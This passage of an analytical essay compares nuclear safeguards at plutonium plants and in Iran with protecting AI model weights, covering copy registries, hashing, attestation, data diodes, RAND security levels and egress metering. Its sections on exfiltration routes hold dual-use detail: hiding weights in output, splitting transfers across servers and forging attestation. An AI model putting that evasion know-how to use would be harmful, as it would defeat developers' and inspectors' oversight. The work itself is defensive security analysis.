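The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in Japan, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides, had a problem of this kind for years. Soon after it opened in 1988, its staff noticed plutonium powder collecting in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the plant had expected each box to retain about 1.5 kg, but three of the 17 boxes held a total of 43 kg.

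The operator, PNC, worked with the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos on an instrument that could measure the powder without opening the boxes. The instrument's overall uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the boxes, the measurement would have an uncertainty of about 10 kg, so it could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a weapon.

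The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant down and spent $100 million cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity. Kuperman and colleagues compare these two years with the IAEA's goal of detecting such a loss within a month. They also note that the agency has never accused Japan of blocking intrusive checks in order to divert material.

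The affair was slow and expensive, but opening the boxes would settle it by showing whether the plutonium was inside or somewhere else.

### A balance sheet for copies

A developer could keep the same kind of books for a model. Weight files are items that staff can count and check exactly. The expected MUF is therefore zero, as in a store of fuel assemblies, and a discrepancy of one copy would be a reason to investigate.

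Suppose a developer begins the month with 40 copies of its best model. Engineers add 12 copies for new servers and delete 10 old ones. At the end of the month, the stocktaking finds 42:

MUF = 40 + 12 − 10 − 42 = 0

Now suppose that halfway through the month an employee sent one of the copies to a computer outside the company. The original file is still on its server, so the stocktaking still finds 42 copies. The result would be the same if the employee sent the file to a hundred computers.

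| What happened, apart from the recorded changes | Copies found | MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 0 |
| An employee sent a copy outside over the network | 42 | 0 |
| An engineer made an extra copy inside the company and did not record it | 43 | −1 |
| An engineer recorded a copy as deleted but kept it on its server | 43 | −1 |
| An engineer recorded a copy as deleted but took it home on its disk | 42 | 0 |
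| A thief stole a disk that held a registered copy | 41 | 1 |

Only the stolen disk shows up as a loss. A thief who can copy the file has no need to take the disk.

The extra copies inside the company appear as gains only if somebody finds them. Staff who check only the devices on the register will find 42 copies and a MUF of zero. To find the 43rd, they have to search machines that are not supposed to hold the model, and even then they will miss it if the engineer has already moved it out of the company.

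The two entries about false deletions correspond to "overstating decreases in inventory" on the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion. A plutonium plant could report that it discarded 10 kg in its waste, discard only 2 kg, and divert the other 8 kg, and its books would still balance. An inspector could catch this by measuring the plutonium in the waste drums. A deleted file leaves nothing comparable to measure, and proving that it was deleted is difficult.

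Comparing the recorded changes with the real ones shows why the equation fails. If the opening count was right and the stocktaking finds every copy inside the boundary, the equation reduces to:

MUF = (additions recorded − additions made) + (removals made − removals recorded)

In this equation, a removal is anything that reduces the inventory inside the facility. Taking out a kilogram of plutonium is a removal whether or not anyone records it. Sending out a copy of a weights file leaves the number of copies inside unchanged, so the equation has no term for copies sent. The equation can reveal an unrecorded loss only if the quantity it counts is conserved.

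The leak at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England shows how useful conservation can be. A pipe feeding one of the plant's measuring tanks broke, and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel ran onto the floor of a shielded cell. Kuperman and colleagues put the plutonium in it at 190 kg, while Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study from the Royal Academy of Engineering, gives 160 kg. The leak lasted at least eight months, partly because several safety detectors were not working. The first warning came in March 2005, when safeguards staff noticed that the measured quantities did not match what the plant should have received. The operator found the leak a month later. Detection came far too late by the agency's standards, but the accountants did notice a loss that nobody had seen, because the leaked material was no longer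 in the tank to be measured.

Better instruments would not give the developer's accountants the same advantage, because their count is already exact. More frequent balances would not help either, because they would show zero material unaccounted for every week instead of every month.

### Treating each copy as production

The best argument for keeping the equation is that nuclear accountants already record the plutonium a reactor makes as an increase in inventory. A developer could record every copy the same way, so an authorised copy for a cloud company would appear as one copy produced and one shipped.

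This would make the books more informative, but it would not help the balance reveal theft. If an employee secretly makes a copy and sends it away, the books omit an increase and a decrease of the same size, so the omissions cancel and MUF is still zero. Only a complete log of copying would reveal the theft, and a developer with such a log would not need the balance.

A reactor's records are easier to check than a log of who has read a weight file. The reactor's operator has to record the power produced and the position of every fuel element, and inspectors can compare those records with measurements of the fuel. Reading a weight file doesn't change it, so inspectors can't tell from the file how often somebody has read it. The computer can log each reading, but someone with enough access to copy the weights may also be able to alter the log. The closest thing to an independent measurement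 is the volume of data leaving the building, which a developer can meter at the boundary.

Another approach is to account for disks rather than the copies on them. Disks are conserved, and an inspector can count them. If people could take weights out of a building only on disks, a missing or extra disk would be good evidence of theft. But a model that serves customers over the internet needs a network connection, so this approach works best for backups and other offline copies.

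### What a register can still do

A register of copies can't show that a copy has been taken, but regulators still have good reasons to want one. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns the few companies whose models are advanced enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

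Appendix 4.2 of that chapter covers model parameters that a company has not released. The first objective in the European Commission's text is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To meet it, companies are to keep "a secure internal registry" of every device and location where they store the parameters. Unlike Krawec's hardware inventory, the registry covers the files themselves.

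A registry alone cannot list "all copies", since nobody can enter an escaped copy whose location the company doesn't know. The next item in the appendix partly makes up for this. Companies are to control access to every device that stores the parameters and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. Such an alert can reveal a theft in progress, which the stocktaking would miss.

A registry is much more useful if it records hashes as well as locations. When training ends, the developer runs the weight file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and stores the result in the registry. To check a copy later, a computer reads the whole file, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so two different files will not match by accident. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second takes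 a little over three minutes to read a 1-terabyte model. Developers usually split large models into many files, in which case the registry needs a hash for each one.

If a developer encrypts each copy of a model's weights with a different key, each encrypted file has its own hash. Accountants can use that hash as a serial number, which they otherwise lack, although anyone who duplicates the encrypted file duplicates the serial number too. An inspector who sees only the encrypted file can confirm that it has not changed since the last visit, but someone has to decrypt it to confirm which model it contains.

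Exact matching works well for checking a declared file but poorly for finding a hidden one. If a file on the register has the wrong hash, the operator has to explain it. But a search of another disk for matching hashes can miss a model stored there in altered form.

The most common findings would probably be ordinary mistakes. An engineer may have left a copy on a test server, or a backup system may have kept a version that everyone thought was gone. A cloud company may still hold an old model after its contract has ended. A server may be running a different version from the one in the records, or somebody may have tampered with the weights. Fixing these problems reduces the number of places where a thief could copy the model. A smaller number of copies is also easier to protect and check, which is one reason RAND, an American research institute, advises developers to centralise their copies.

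A register can also help investigators after a theft. If an exact copy of a model turns up on a foreign server, the developer can identify the version from its hash. If only three machines ever held that version, the investigation can begin with those. This fails if the thief altered the file, or if the version was on thousands of servers.

A developer hiding a copy from an outside inspector, however, has to conceal a surplus, whereas a state that has diverted plutonium has to conceal a shortage. The state may borrow material from another plant for the length of the inspection or put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and inspectors have developed ways to catch both. The developer can show the inspector 42 genuine files, all with the right hash, and not mention the 43rd.

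The threshold of one copy also makes spot checks less efficient. The IAEA calculates how many items to check with this formula:

items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to falsify to take a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. A diverter has to empty eight of them, so inspectors can check 32 and have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container. If a register lists 100 copies and a single false entry matters, D is 1 and inspectors have to check 95 for the same chance of finding it. They might as well check all 100, which is feasible because computers can calculate the hashes in parallel.

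Under the EU code, the company keeps the registry for its own use. Appendix 4.5 also provides for regular reviews by independent outside security experts, who could compare the registry with the devices, but only if the company's own expertise is inadequate and only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. A request for information could presumably cover the registry. None of this resembles the routine visits that IAEA inspectors make to a plutonium plant.

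The list of signatories is the clearest public evidence about compliance. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole code, and xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter alone. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Signing commits a company to keeping a registry, but it is not evidence that the registry is complete, and a company that has overlooked a copy may sincerely believe its registry is complete.

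## Containment and surveillance: seals, enclosures and keys around a weight file

A register of copies can become inaccurate the day after someone checks it. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with plutonium between stocktakings, and they address it through containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals, cameras and sensors that show whether anyone has reached the material. These devices mainly save inspectors work at a plutonium store, but they would have to provide most of the protection for a weight file, because no later count can reveal a copy that got out.

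### Seals, cameras and the measurement behind them

Suppose inspectors measure a can of plutonium oxide, watch the operator lock it in a vault, and put a seal on the door. If they find the seal and the walls intact on their next visit, they can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

Passive seals are single-use loops of wire or optical fibre, each with a number and markings that are hard to forge. Active seals are reusable and contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and logs every opening and closing. Anyone with pliers can open either kind, but should not be able to hide having done so. Inspectors also have to examine the container itself, because a thief could leave the seal intact and cut through a wall.

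Unattended monitors take measurements with no inspector present. At reactors refueled while running, for example, detectors count the spent fuel bundles going to the storage pond. Radiation sensors at a doorway can register nuclear material passing through. Where the state agrees, the equipment transmits its data to the agency, with cryptographic proof of which device produced the data. It also reports its own condition, so the agency learns of a failing camera in time to fix it.

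Devices sometimes fail, and people sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. When this happens, the IAEA verifies the material again rather than assuming that some is missing. If everything is there, inspectors can apply a new seal and continue. The agency therefore describes accountancy as the measure of fundamental importance, with containment and surveillance as complementary measures. Where re-measuring would be difficult, it normally uses two containment and surveillance measures together, so that one still covers the material if the other fails.

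### What the agency lost in Iran

Iran's case shows how much depends on whether inspectors can measure again. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted far more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement requires, including surveillance of the workshops that made rotors and bellows, parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the 2015 agreement altogether. The agency still had cameras in some workshops, but in June 2022 Iran decided to remove those too. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* puts the number at 27, while about 40 others stayed because the ordinary agreement covered them.

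Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said at the time that the chance of reconstructing the record was "very, very small". According to the Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, he also warned that nobody could enter a new agreement "without knowing what your baseline is". By September 2025 the IAEA could no longer restore its knowledge of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

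Inspectors were able to follow the enriched uranium for longer, and were still verifying it when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the attacks began, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the whole amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of even one within a month.

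Seventeen months later, the IAEA still could not say how much of the uranium was left or where it was. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing. According to the agency's latest confidential report, dated 13 November and described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

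Inspectors returned to most of Iran's undamaged facilities between August 2025 and February 2026. But Iran did not let them into any of the bombed ones, and in November 2025 it ended an agreement on inspection procedures that its foreign minister had signed in Cairo two months earlier. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss wider inspections while it is under threat of attack, and the agency has urged it to consider "technical and gradual measures".

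The IAEA says in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that it needs a special report from Iran on its enriched uranium, updated design information for the damaged plants, and access to check both. Inspectors could then weigh the uranium, take samples and compare the total with 440.9 kg. The result might be inexact, since the bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the material. But if Iran has moved 100 kg elsewhere, there will be 100 kg less in the tunnels, and Iran will have to explain the difference.

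This does not work for centrifuges that Iran made without monitoring, because inspectors can count the machines they see but have no independent figure for how many there should be. They can only check whether Iran's own figure is consistent with everything else they know. Copies of a model are more like these centrifuges than like the uranium. If anything, they are a harder case, because copying a file needs none of the special materials or machine tools that a centrifuge workshop needs.

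### Encryption and attested chips

Engineers have a counterpart for most of the IAEA's equipment. For the vault, they can use encryption. The developer encrypts the weight file and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. Someone who steals a disk then gets a terabyte of data they can't read. This helps a good deal with backups and disks in transit, and it lets guards concentrate on a few keys instead of many disks. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper.

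Chips can't run encrypted weights at a useful speed, so something has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing restricts where this can happen. It is a feature of recent processors, including Nvidia's AI chips since the H100, that isolates a running program from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read its data. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The developer can arrange to release the key only to such an environment, using attestation:

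1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and publishes a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of its firmware and of the software it is about to run.
3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
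5. If everything matches, the server sends the model's key in a form that only this chip can decrypt. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

Attestation resembles an inspector's check of a seal, except that it happens before every use and takes a fraction of a second. It shows which software received the key, but even approved software may have a bug that leaks the weights.

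It also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. In some cases these included attestation keys, which let an operator pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a developer can limit the risk from outsiders with good guards. It is a serious worry for an inspector who suspects the developer, because the developer already has that access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

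### Enclosures, one-way links and shared keys

One response is to put the hardware in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. Scher and Thiergart discuss a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A secure processor sits beside the AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Opening the enclosure destroys the chip, whereas an IAEA seal only leaves evidence of tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

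Unlike a fuel assembly in a vault, weights can leave an unopened enclosure through the cable that carries its ordinary traffic. The containment therefore has to include every connection.

Operators of sensitive networks already use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light detector at the other, so data physically cannot flow backwards. A diode that points inwards is nearly ideal for a backup vault, because files can enter and nothing can leave over the link. A site that serves users also has to send answers out, but the operator can limit how much data it sends.

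Two-person access is the simplest of these measures and the oldest. A developer can require two employees to approve any action that exposes the weights, or enforce the rule mathematically by splitting the key:

share 1 = a random number as long as the key

share 2 = key XOR share 1

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Anyone with both shares can recover the key by XORing them, but either share alone is only a random number.

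Inspectors could hold one of the two shares of the key. The developer would then need their approval to start the model on a new server, and the inspectors could require an entry in the register first. The IAEA has a similar arrangement for some irreversible steps. Before an operator welds a canister of spent fuel shut, for example, an automated system can confirm that the agency has the data it needs and that the data match the operator's declaration. For weights, the two shares would have to be combined inside hardware that both sides trust, because a developer's engineer who saw the complete key could use it without the inspectors' approval.

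### RAND's security levels and its closed data centre

How strong these measures need to be depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by RAND in May 2024, defines five security levels, each corresponding to a type of attacker. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop that type of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
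|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber units on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

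The IAEA's threshold is an amount of plutonium, whereas RAND's scale grades the attacker's capability. Grading the attacker suits weights because every successful thief gets the same file. The levels are a planning tool rather than a measurement, since nobody can run a billion-dollar attack on a data centre to test its security.

In 2024 level 5 was a distant goal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for it that RAND thinks developers could build with proven technology. The design covers facilities that run finished models for users. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes to make links one-way. Engineers would keep critical components as simple as possible. They would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of these components, and of the protocols between the parts, meet their specifications.

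The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A user could not freely connect the model to email, company databases and the web, as people now do with AI agents. Engineers could not improve the serving software every week, and technicians could not walk in to replace a faulty part. RAND therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they are unsuitable for general use.

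Most copies of a commercial model would thus remain in ordinary data centres. The design also does not cover training or research, where staff constantly change the code and save new snapshots. A developer could run its best model at level 5 for a defence ministry and at level 3 for everyone else, but a thief would then target the level 3 site. The extra protection keeps the weights secret only if the closed centre holds every copy.

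### Binding a model to one instance

A more ambitious idea is to let people copy the encrypted file but make the copies useless. Gomes, in his defence of open-weight models, lists "single-instance enforcement" among the hardware measures against covert large-scale deployment, citing 2025 work by Vasileiadis and colleagues. The aim is to tie a protected program to a single running instance, so that a clone will not start.

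Ordinary attestation doesn't achieve this. If an operator saves the encrypted state of an enclave and starts it twice, both instances pass because both run approved software on genuine hardware. Preventing this requires a record, kept outside the enclave, that an instance is already running. One way to keep that record is a licence server. The first instance to start creates a new key inside its chip and registers it with the server, which then refuses all other instances until the first gives up the licence or fails to renew it within a set time, such as ten minutes.

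If it worked, this would partly solve the central problem of accounting for weights. The file would still be easy to copy, but the licence, like a kilogram of plutonium, could be in only one place at a time, so moving it to a second machine would remove it from the first. A developer could then draw up a meaningful material balance, at least for licences. If it had issued 40 licences, it could count the running instances and treat a 41st as an anomaly.

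There are good reasons to doubt that this is close. The prototypes handle small enclaves, whereas one instance of a 1-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100s. Each chip must attest, and the system must also protect the links between chips. In a service with 13,000 chips that each restart once a month, the licence server must distinguish more than 400 restarts a day from cloning attempts. With short renewal periods, a network fault cuts off paying customers, while with long ones a licence may stay locked to a dead machine for hours. Engineers may well solve these problems, but the prototypes do not show that they have.

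A deeper limitation is that the binding applies to the licence, not the weights. If anyone extracts the decrypted weights even once, through a bug or a physical attack, they have an ordinary file that runs on ordinary chips. Millions of existing AI chips don't require a licence, and Gomes acknowledges such legacy hardware as a difficulty. A model that runs only on approved chips with permission from a server is also not open-weight in the usual sense, even if anyone may download the encrypted file.

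### After an alarm

Suppose the cameras in a plutonium store fail for an hour, and the inspectors think there is a 1% chance that somebody stole a can during that time. They count and measure the cans. If everything is there, the chance of a theft falls to practically zero.

Now suppose the same thing happens in a server room. The inspectors recompute the hash of every weight file, and all of them match. By Bayes' rule, the chance that somebody took a copy is now

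P(copied | match) = p × P(match | copied) ÷ [p × P(match | copied) + (1 − p) × P(match | not copied)]

where p is the chance before the check. Copying doesn't alter the original, so the files are certain to match in either case. Both conditional probabilities are 1, and the formula reduces to p. The inspectors have learned that nobody damaged the files, but the chance of theft is still 1%.

The doubt also accumulates. After 50 independent incidents like this one, the chance that at least one led to a theft is about 39%, and inspecting the original files will not reduce it. In a plutonium store, inspectors would have resolved each incident as it occurred, so the doubt would not have accumulated.

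It can help if network records show that almost nothing left the building during the hour, or if door logs show that nobody entered. If the room held only encrypted files and the key was elsewhere, the incident hardly matters, because a thief could have taken nothing useful. Encryption shrinks the area where a gap in surveillance is serious, which is probably the best argument for encrypting weights everywhere except in the chips that run them.

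But all of this evidence comes from other parts of the containment system. If the same administrator controls the cameras, the door logs and the network meter, one dishonest person can switch off all of them. An inspector at a plutonium store can accept a mediocre seal because accurate scales would reveal missing material, but no measurement of a weight file would reveal that it had been copied. The IAEA's practice of doubling up measures where re-measurement is difficult would therefore have to be standard for weights, with separate people and separate power supplies for each measure.

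### Who would check the containment

RAND's designs are for a developer that wants to prevent theft of its weights. Under an international agreement, an inspector also has to consider that the developer, or its government, may want to move a copy out. Much of the equipment protects against only one of these threats. A key module that the developer administers is a sound defence against foreign spies, but it gives an inspector very little assurance, because the developer can use it to decrypt as many copies as it likes.

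The IAEA has decades of experience inspecting parties that may be cheating. It tests its equipment for weaknesses before approving it, and if it shares a device with a plant operator, written procedures keep its results independent. An AI inspectorate would start with chips whose keys come from the manufacturer. If the United States and China were inspecting each other, Chinese inspectors would have to trust that Nvidia, an American company, had not certified a few extra keys for the US government. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei in the same way.

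Scher and Thiergart start from this situation and ask how the two governments could verify a bilateral agreement, assuming strong political commitment and opponents with a state's resources. Under these assumptions, they propose keeping the weights in a few closely monitored places. More generally, they advise that access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors who can enter the building could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, without waiting for a secure attestation system.

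They propose doing checks that require sensitive material in a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties accept as secure enough not to leak. They also propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group but a very slow link to the outside. They intend this to stop a company from secretly training across several sites while still letting it serve text. It would also make stealing a large file slower.

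They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Such testimony supplements the measurements in nuclear safeguards, but with weights it may be the only evidence that somebody made a copy during a camera failure, because no later inspection of the file can establish that it was copied.

Developers and governments would object that every inspector is another potential thief. Iran has made a similar complaint to the IAEA about the confidentiality of inspection data, citing an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, Associated Press reported. Leaking weights would be worse than leaking the layout of an enrichment plant, because it would give an enemy the model itself rather than just useful information. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on attested hardware or supervised checks on the developer's machines, without ever handling decrypted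 weights, which again requires equipment both sides trust.

Confining weights to a few inspected sites would reduce these problems, because each site could have better equipment and more inspectors. However, the developer would have slower service for distant users and fewer partnerships with cloud companies. A government that already regards the model as a strategic asset might accept these drawbacks.

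The plan also needs the baseline that Grossi asked for in Iran. If a model has been on thousands of servers for a year before the agreement takes effect, inspectors can seal every copy they find and still not know whether others exist. Verified confinement can therefore only cover models whose weights have been under seal since training began, so inspectors have to be in the data centre before the first snapshot is saved.

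## Timely detection: how long a copy takes to leave and to be used

Inspectors have to discover a loss early enough for governments to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore bases its inspection schedule on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. A thief with a complete weight file can start using it almost at once, so a developer has to detect the theft before the transfer finishes.

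### Conversion time and the inspection calendar

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 glossary estimates it pessimistically, assuming that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the device, so a real weapon would take somewhat longer.

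The agency's detection goals appear in the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which has the same conversion times:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either, and fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
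| Low enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection, and the agency uses it to decide how often to inspect. If a state needs up to three months to extract plutonium from spent fuel, inspectors who check the fuel every three months should discover a diversion by about the time the plutonium is ready. Other governments can then demand the material back, impose sanctions or threaten force, and the state can no longer use any plutonium they recover.

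Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time for its material, and for metal it is much longer. If inspectors come every 30 days and a state takes plutonium metal at a random moment, the next visit falls within the ten-day conversion time only about one time in three. If the state takes the metal the day after a visit, it has the components almost three weeks before the next one. Regular inspections alone therefore do not guarantee timely detection, but the agency can reduce the risk with seals, cameras and random inspections at short notice.

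The goals also vary with what the agency knows about a state. It may allow more time for detection if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, presumably because such a state would first have to build secret plants. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon. The agency now sets its performance targets state by state.

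### The same clock for weights

Suppose a thief has a complete, unencrypted copy of a 1-terabyte model. Under the agency's assumptions, the thief already has at least thirteen H100 chips and has tested the software on an open-weight model of similar size, which corresponds to practising with dummy weapon parts. The thief then only has to load the file into the chips' memory, which takes a few minutes.

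A less prepared thief might need a few days to rent chips, and might need custom software for a model with an unusual design. But the developer can't rely on this delay, because the thief can do all of this before the theft. Hours or less seems a reasonable estimate of the conversion time.

Hourly inspections would not reliably detect the theft of model weights before the thief uses or copies them. If inspectors discover missing plutonium an hour after it left, the state still has weeks of work to do before it can use the material in a weapon, and the material is still in one place or a few. An hour after a weight file has left, the thief may be running the model and may have stored copies in several countries. Even if the police seize the disk that holds the first copy, they can't know whether others exist.

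The only time when detection can prevent the theft is therefore the transfer itself:

time to notice + time to cut the connection < time to transfer the file

The developer can shorten the detection time with automatic alarms. It can also lengthen the time a copy takes to leave, because it owns the connection through which the weights would travel and can decide how fast data moves over it. A plutonium plant cannot lengthen the conversion time, which depends on chemistry and on the state's own factories.

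### Counting what leaves

The material balance fails for weights because it has no term for copies sent out. A meter on the outgoing connection measures this missing quantity. It can't tell whether the data are weights, but it can set a lower limit on how long a theft takes:

minimum transfer time = file size ÷ usable outgoing rate

The usable rate is the amount of data per day that a thief can send out, over all routes combined, before somebody stops it. The formula does not depend on how the thief got in or which program sends the data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, so nobody can have stolen more than that.

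On an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is modest for a data centre, a thief could copy out a 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 terabyte a day, the minimum rises to one day. The theft would probably take longer, because finishing in a day would use the whole allowance and leave none for sending answers to customers.

A careful thief would use a small share of the traffic and leave the rest alone. Someone who controls a server could conceal pieces of the model in its ordinary output, but Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that checking the output can reduce the share usable for this to less than 0.5%. The calculation then becomes:

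1 TB a day × 0.5% = 5 GB a day

1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB a day = 200 days

This is a large gain from a measure that needs fairly few resources, but it has conditions. The tests used models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the 0.5% comes from the largest of these, which is still far smaller than a terabyte-sized model. The result also depends on the assumptions that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, that nobody has falsified the logs, and that nobody has compromised the server that does the checking. These assumptions are reasonable for a developer protecting itself against outsiders, but an inspector who suspects the developer would first have to verify all three.

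The formula should use the file size of the smallest version worth stealing. If a thief can compress the model to half its stored size, the 200 days become 100. Nobody knows how much further future methods will reduce the size, so a developer should leave a generous margin when setting a limit.

The rate has to be the total across every site that holds a copy. Suppose 40 sites each have a usable rate of 5 gigabytes a day. A thief who has broken into all of them and takes a different part of the model from each can take 200 gigabytes a day, so stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model takes five days instead of 200. This is another reason to keep a model at only a few sites.

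A network meter also can't detect a disk that someone carries out of the building. One ordinary disk can hold the whole model, so a strict limit on network transfers makes carrying the weights out more attractive. The developer's containment measures (searches, sealed enclosures and one-way links) have to cover every route the meter does not cover.

### Fast leaks, slow leaks and false alarms

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt from protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity at once. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion with interim checks, and for protracted diversion by evaluating the material balance at the end of the period.

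Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues similarly divide leaks of weights by speed. A fast leak finishes before a human can intervene. In their example, a thief compromises 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, so a meter on each server might show nothing unusual while total traffic at the boundary jumps. An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, which gives the security team a chance to respond. A slow leak lasts months or years.

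An alarm on total traffic can catch a fast leak, but it has to allow for harmless variation, as the yearly balance at a plutonium plant does. The developer knows exactly how many bytes left but can't be sure what they contained, and legitimate traffic varies from day to day.

Suppose a service sends out an average of 1,000 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 100 gigabytes. An alarm that goes off on 5% of days when no weights are stolen would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and the staff would soon ignore it. A yearly nuclear balance with the same 5% rate produces one false alarm in 20 years. To match that with a daily check, the developer has to set the alarm at 1,364 gigabytes, which is 3.64 standard deviations above the average.

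A thief could then take the model at different speeds:

| Stolen per day | Days to take 1 TB | Chance of an alarm from daily totals | Chance of an alarm from the total over the whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 200 GB | 5 | 23% | 90% |
| 50 GB | 20 | 2% | 29% |
| 5 GB | 200 | 3% | 11% |

The last column uses an alarm level that also produces one false alarm in 20 years. It overstates the developer's chance of detecting a leak, because it assumes that someone happens to add up the traffic over exactly the right period. It also assumes that the daily variations are random. If the number of customers is growing by a few per cent a month, the growth hides a slow leak, just as a scale reading 1% too high can hide a slow theft of plutonium. In the bottom row, the 3% chance of detection is hardly more than the chance of a false alarm over 200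 days without a leak.

The top row also has a timing problem. If a computer adds up the traffic at midnight and someone reads the alarm the next morning, the theft will already be over. A limit that automatically blocks traffic above 1,364 gigabytes would stop the thief after about 364 gigabytes on an average day. This is probably the most important practical difference from nuclear safeguards, where governments have time to discuss a loss after inspectors report it. An alarm for weights has to trigger the response automatically, at least for a fast leak, and the developer has to accept that it will sometimes cut off honest customers.

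For slow leaks, the developer needs a better explanation of its ordinary traffic. It can compare what the meter recorded with what its own records account for:

unexplained data = data sent out − answers to recorded requests − approved transfers

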